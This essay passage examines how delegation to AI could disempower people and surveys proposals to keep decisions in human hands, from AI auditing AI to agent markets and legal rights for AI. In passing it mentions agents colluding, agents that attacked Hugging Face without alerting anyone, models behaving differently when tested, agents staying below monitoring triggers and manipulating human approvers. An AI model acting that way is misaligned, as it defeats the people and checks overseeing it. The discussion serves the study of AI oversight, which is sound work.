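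The estimate uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads", the level just below AL5, means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the work is fully autonomous, but more than 90% is at the "leads" level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction.

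Claude does not decide what a quarter of Anthropic's research should be about. A researcher might ask it to find out why a training run has slowed down, and Claude might choose the tests, run them and write a fix. The researcher would have set the aim but left most of the other choices to Claude.

The rise is fast, but Anthropic's measurement of it is rough and based on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI work carries a risk.

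Software also does most of the supervising. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. One program checked every action in advance, and another flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those a week, or one in 2,000, reached a person.

Anthropic's experience also shows how the pressure to remove people can build up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck there. Suppose a program takes nine hours to write and one hour to review. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the job takes 1.9 hours, and more than half of that is review. The reviewer works as fast as before, but the company has much more to gain from doing without her. This is evidence for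 both Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people will do the checking and the claim that competition will make their checking look expensive.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic sees itself on a path where people keep control of the direction and a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. Even if that happens, the control would belong to those 100 people, and the thousands whose work the company no longer needs would lose the influence that came with that work.

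Anthropic's customers also commonly delegate work to AI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that 77% of companies' use of Claude through its programming interface involved automation, which often meant handing over a whole task. Developers use that interface to build automated software, so the figure probably overstates how much companies delegate in general.

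Outsiders have trouble checking what happens inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually close access to the company. METR published its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

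### What would count for or against the argument

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. More delegation alone would not confirm the argument, because people delegate constantly and can often take the work back. A further rise in Claude's 26% would therefore matter less than whether Anthropic could reduce that figure if it tried.

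Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring labour's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision, among other things. They report that labour's share in the United States has stayed near 60% for over a century. If it remained there for years after AI systems could do most office work, the second premise would look doubtful. The third would also look doubtful if companies that kept human approval earned about as much as their rivals.

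A falling labour share would support only the economic part of the argument. To test the political part, researchers could compare democracies that began with similar institutions but came to rely on AI companies for different shares of their revenue. If the argument is right, courts, elections and public services should deteriorate first where governments need their citizens least. If the governments most dependent on AI companies stayed as responsive to citizens as the others, that would be good evidence against the argument.

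Failed attempts to reverse a decision to hand work to AI would be the most direct evidence for this argument. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that companies which stop hiring junior staff also stop producing the experts they will need later. Suppose a bank has let AI agents make its loan decisions for fifteen years and then wants people to make them again. It would need to find enough experienced loan officers. If nobody has learned the job since the agents took over, the bank can't reverse its decision, even if its profits rose every year.

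## Institutions proposed to keep decisions in human hands

A rule that made every bank keep some loan officers in practice would stop any of them from gaining an advantage by letting theirs go. Proposals for such rules, and for institutions to apply them, fall into four families:

| Proposal | Who decides | What the AI systems do | How a person could overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks among AI systems | Whoever holds a role such as judge or regulator | Audit and report one another | Appeal to the officeholder, or refuse to deal with an offender |
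| Bounded services | A person who chooses between plans | Each does one task and stops | Withhold the next instruction |
| Designed markets | People set the rules, and agents make the trades | Bid, trade and carry out contracts | Refuse a large bid, halt trading or change the rules |
| AI-assisted deliberation | The people who deliberate, or whoever consults them | Draft common statements and carry arguments between groups | Reject or amend the draft |

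### AI systems that check one another

Developers commonly train a model by rewarding the answers that people rate highly. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and argue that it can't work for billions of agents. They propose institutional alignment, which would keep agents' behaviour acceptable through roles and rules like those of courts, markets and bureaucracies. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury may do, whoever fills those roles.

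Branches of government would use their own AI systems to check those of companies and of one another, and companies would check the government's systems in turn. A labour department's system might audit a company's hiring software for unfair effects on some groups of applicants. A court's system might examine whether a government agency's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Evans and colleagues expect that, without such systems, regulators would rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to police trading platforms that use AI to collude.

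The proposals state that people will stay in these institutions, but they don't specify which roles only a person may hold. If AI systems run the audit, write the company's reply and hear the appeal, a job applicant's rejection can go through all three checks without reaching a person who can overrule the AI systems. Reserving the last appeal for a person with the power to order a new decision would fix this, as long as that person had time to look at the case.

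David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, proposes relying more on rivalry between AIs than on official bodies. He rejects three common pictures of future AI, which *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023) lists as a corporate slave, an ever-expanding blob and a single all-powerful "skynet". In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he instead proposes separate AIs of roughly equal strength that compete for rewards, especially for catching one another misbehaving.

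Brin proposes that each AI have a registered name and a "soul kernel", a part of its program that stays in one particular piece of hardware. Customers and rivals could query the kernel, much as they might check a driving licence, to confirm which AI they were dealing with. He thinks an identity code alone would be too easy to fake. People and companies would refuse to deal with any AI that had no valid kernel, and he expects this practice to spread faster than legislation could. An AI that exposed a fraud might earn extra memory or processing power.

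Brin argues from history that people have only ever restrained the powerful by making them compete, lawyer against lawyer and company against company. He also thinks only AIs will be fast enough to catch other AIs. He admits he doesn't know whether making AIs compete will work. His later book, as Brin (2026) summarises it, adds "disputation arenas", formal proceedings in which opponents test what an AI claims and does.

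The plan fails if the rivals collude, and separate names may do little to prevent that. Suppose 20 agents take part in a fraud and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

If they are copies of one model that decide alike, it is 0.9. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved more like such copies, since none of them alerted a human. They are not a fair test of Brin's plan, because most were copies of one model and nobody had offered them a reward for reporting. But his plan would need the agents to have different models as well as different names.

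Such variety may be hard to find. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects agents that write, interpret and enforce rules to run on a handful of base models, because the leading ones are far better than the rest. He calls the result a "legal monoculture", in which one model's quirks and values spread to every agent built on it. An auditor built on the same model as the hiring software may share its blind spots, just as nine AI judges counted as only about two independent votes.

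Rewards for denouncing rivals would also encourage false accusations, so somebody has to judge the accusations. Brin declines to design a court for this. Competition between human lawyers helps because a judge can follow both arguments, but a human judge might not be able to follow a dispute between two much faster and cleverer AIs.

### Bounded services in place of one agent

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services as a way to avoid having to restrain such powerful agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises the proposal's central claim that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many coordinated services, each limited to a task, than from one general agent.

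If a city wanted a bridge, one service would forecast traffic, a second would draft designs and a third would look for flaws in them. The council would choose a design before another service ordered the steel. Each service would finish when it delivered its result, so none would have a lasting goal that the council could block. In his more recent essays, Drexler keeps this structure and emphasises planning more, with some systems drafting rival proposals, others criticising them and people choosing among them.

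Under this arrangement, people can overrule the AI systems by doing nothing. If a council dislikes every bridge design, it can choose not to order the steel, whereas a mayor who vetoes a finished budget has to act before a deadline and deal with the consequences.

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, accept much of Drexler's picture but warn that services that can call one another may together amount to a general intelligence that nobody set out to build. They call this a patchwork AGI. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do any task people routinely do. Their example is a financial report that no single agent could produce, so one agent finds the company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a fourth assigns these jobs and writes the summary. Common standards for messages between agents make such combinations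 easier. A better program for coordinating agents could suddenly turn a loose network into a far more capable one, and people might not notice right away.

People could also end up as the bounded services. In one version of the scenario, the network sets the objectives and hires human experts for narrow tasks or physical work. An engineer might inspect a bridge weld for such a network but have no say in decisions about the bridge.

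Bounded services protect human decisions only while somebody keeps them separate. A company can save a week by letting a design service order steel directly, and each shortcut like this will look harmless. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters that exchange unusually many messages. These signs might show that the services have merged, but a regulator would still need the authority to separate them.

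### Markets in which everyone starts equal

Designed markets would put rules on those connections. In an earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) predict that agents will soon trade with one another faster than people can supervise. They expect this trade, without deliberate design, to merge with the ordinary economy, so that a failure in one could spread to the other. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. They propose keeping the agents' trading partly separate, perhaps with its own currency, and controlling how it connects to the rest of the economy.

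They also want to stop people with better agents from getting better deals, as early studies suggest they will. Their solution, borrowed from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is to give everyone the same amount of the agents' currency and have the agents bid for shared resources on their users' behalf. The result is fair if it passes Dworkin's envy test, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

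Suppose Leila and two neighbours, Tomas and Ines, share a van. There are three slots this weekend, each person needs only one, and each person's agent has 100 credits. The first three rows of the table show what each slot is worth to each person, in credits they could otherwise save for another week.

| | Friday night | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | 70 | 30 | 5 |
| Tomas | 60 | 50 | 10 |
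| Ines | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Price | 40 | 25 | 0 |

The auction looks for prices at which every slot has exactly one taker, and the prices in the last row work. Leila gains 70 − 40 = 30 from Friday and only 5 from either other slot, so her agent buys Friday. Tomas gains most from Saturday (25) and Ines from Sunday (20). Leila keeps 60 credits, Tomas keeps 75 and Ines keeps 100.

The result passes the envy test. Tomas prefers Friday to Saturday, but he values Saturday with 75 credits at 125 and Leila's Friday with 60 credits at only 120. The same comparison holds for the other two.

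Equal budgets do not make the agents equally good, as Tomašev and colleagues concede. Suppose Leila usually takes the bus, so her agent wrongly concludes that Friday is worth only 30 to her. Prices of 30, 22 and 0 then clear the market. Tomas gets Friday, Leila gets Saturday and keeps 78 credits, and Ines gets Sunday. By Leila's own values, her slot and credits are worth 108, while Tomas's slot and his remaining 70 credits would be worth 140. She has reason to envy him, but her agent would report that the test has been passed. Tomašev and colleagues allow the test to use the agents' judgements in place of their users', which would hide the mistake here.

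One proposal is for agents to ask for approval before making high bids. Leila could then stop her agent from overspending, but not from bidding too little, because an agent that undervalues the Friday slot wouldn't bid high enough to need approval. She would be better protected if she could see and correct the value her agent assigns to each slot before the auction.

The auction also leaves out anyone who has no agent or doesn't want one. It needs a way to check that each budget belongs to a real person, or one neighbour could register ten fictional people. If people could freely buy credits with ordinary money, they would no longer start on equal terms.

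*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes turning such a market into a safety system with four layers: the market's own rules, minimum standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof record would log its actions. Circuit breakers would slow or halt trading if, for example, one group of agents began to monopolise computing power. Some triggers would be secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. Certified human overseers could investigate and intervene.

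Before a risky job, an agent would also deposit a bond that it would lose if it behaved maliciously or negligently. If it could gain 1,000 credits by cheating and had a 20% chance of being caught, the bond would have to exceed 1,000 ÷ 0.2 = 5,000 credits to make cheating unprofitable. A large company could afford this more easily than Leila could, so requiring bonds might also concentrate the market among a few large companies.

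Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages, which makes collusion hard to detect. Safety checks cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes a separation of powers among agents, concedes that its rules against monopoly don't solve this either. A capable system might also overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve its actions.

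The most serious weakness is that somebody must run the registry, the records and the circuit breakers, so a decentralised market would depend on a central authority. If a company, a government or the agents themselves took control of these systems, they could switch off the safeguards or use them against everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues have no settled way to prevent this.

### AI help for human deliberation

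Markets record how much people want things, but they don't help people change their minds or work out together what they want. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator for that purpose, the Habermas Machine, and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses those predictions to simulate an election among the drafts. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

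More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiment. They preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and their opinions tended to move closer together. The human mediators were other participants rather than professionals, so this result doesn't show that the machine is better than a skilled mediator. Agreement is also a doubtful measure of success, because the system did not check facts.

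*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to let people write rules for an AI system. About 1,000 American adults proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, and Anthropic trained a model on the principles that won broad support. About half of the ideas overlapped with the company's own list. The model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's list and did about as well at language and mathematics.

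In *Collective Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg (2025) proposes a way for large groups to talk in real time. He cites research finding that conversations work best with four to seven people, so his system splits a crowd into groups of about that size and adds an AI "surrogate" to each. The surrogate picks out the main points and passes them to the surrogates in other groups, which bring them into the conversation there. This lets a good argument reach everyone and limits a loud person to dominating one small group.

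Rosenberg reports these results:

- About 240 people guessed the number of gumballs in a jar. Their average error was 55% alone, 25% when a program combined their separate guesses, and 12% when they talked in 47 linked groups.
- Groups of 35 took an IQ test together and scored 128. The median member scored 100, and a method that combined separate answers scored 115.
- Groups of 25 baseball fans picked fantasy teams each week for ten weeks, with an extra AI agent supplying statistics. They reached the 73rd percentile, while their members averaged the 50th.

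These are real gains over the average member, but Rosenberg writes that the goal should be to outperform every participant. In a group of 35 with scores spread like the general population's, the best member would on average score a little over 130, so a group score of 128 doesn't show collective intelligence in the strict sense. The baseball result doesn't show how much the AI agent contributed either. Although 87% of participants agreed that its information had improved their decisions, this is their opinion rather than the result of a comparison.

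Rosenberg also has a commercial interest, because he works for Unanimous AI, which makes the software used in these experiments. The company's staff helped run them. Some of the studies had co-authors at Carnegie Mellon University, but tests by teams with no commercial interest would be more convincing.

All three systems let people easily reject what the AI produces, by criticising a draft or arguing with a surrogate. But a company could run such a consultation every month and ignore the results. No law changed because of the Habermas Machine's statements. Anthropic decided which public principles to train on, and later used only one of these, about respect for disability rights, in its Claude 3 models.

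Consultation would give people a real share in the decision if the organiser had to adopt the result or put it to a binding vote. The surrogates would then also need auditing, because they choose which points to pass on and how strongly to word them. Whoever controlled them could weaken an argument across many conversations without removing it.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will soon require human oversight of "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants and judging whether someone should get a loan. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

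These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but a bank could also lose the loan officers capable of overseeing its system before the duties apply.

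Kolt considers future AI agents more capable than people and finds problems that a stop button won't solve, the first of which is punishment. Suppose the founder of a start-up tells three agents to research a market, design a product and write a pitch to investors, and one of them commits fraud. The agent isn't a legal person, and it may be hard to hold the founder responsible for something she neither ordered nor knew about. The law could threaten to disable agents or confiscate their assets. But developers may not want to build in such penalties, people may be unable to enforce them against a more capable system, and the threat may not deter the agents.

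One alternative is to design agents that treat the law as a standard for their own conduct, whether or not anyone is watching. Kolt thinks this is desirable but doubts that anyone knows how to do it. Tests may not show whether it has worked, because models often detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

A second problem arises when AI systems help to write the rules. In 2023, a city in Brazil passed a law that ChatGPT had drafted. Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude, which is meant to guide the model's behaviour, lists several Claude models as contributors. An agent that drafts rules on digital currencies could make the rules lenient towards agents that trade those currencies. This would matter even if the agent were not scheming, because people already distrust laws that companies write for themselves.

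AI systems could also change the law too quickly for people to keep track of it. A right of appeal is of little use to someone who can't understand the decision or the law behind it. AI systems could enforce the law too thoroughly as well. Police now overlook most minor offences because they have no time for them. Agents that caught every one could make civil disobedience impossible, and people who wanted to challenge an unjust rule might face penalties before a court had heard them. Kolt calls the possible result legal disempowerment, in which people gradually lose the ability to take part in their own legal system.

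Salib and Goldstein (2026) instead propose giving AI systems some legal rights. They model the relationship between people and advanced AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first, even though both would lose heavily in the conflict. If AIs could make contracts, hold property and bring claims in court, as companies can, each side would have more to gain from peaceful trade.

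Kolt warns that this could backfire, because corporations have used similar rights to shape the law in their own favour. It would also make AI systems harder to overrule. If a town signed a ten-year contract with an AI to run its buses and then changed its mind, the council would have to go to court instead of simply switching the system off, and the AI could argue that the town owed it damages.
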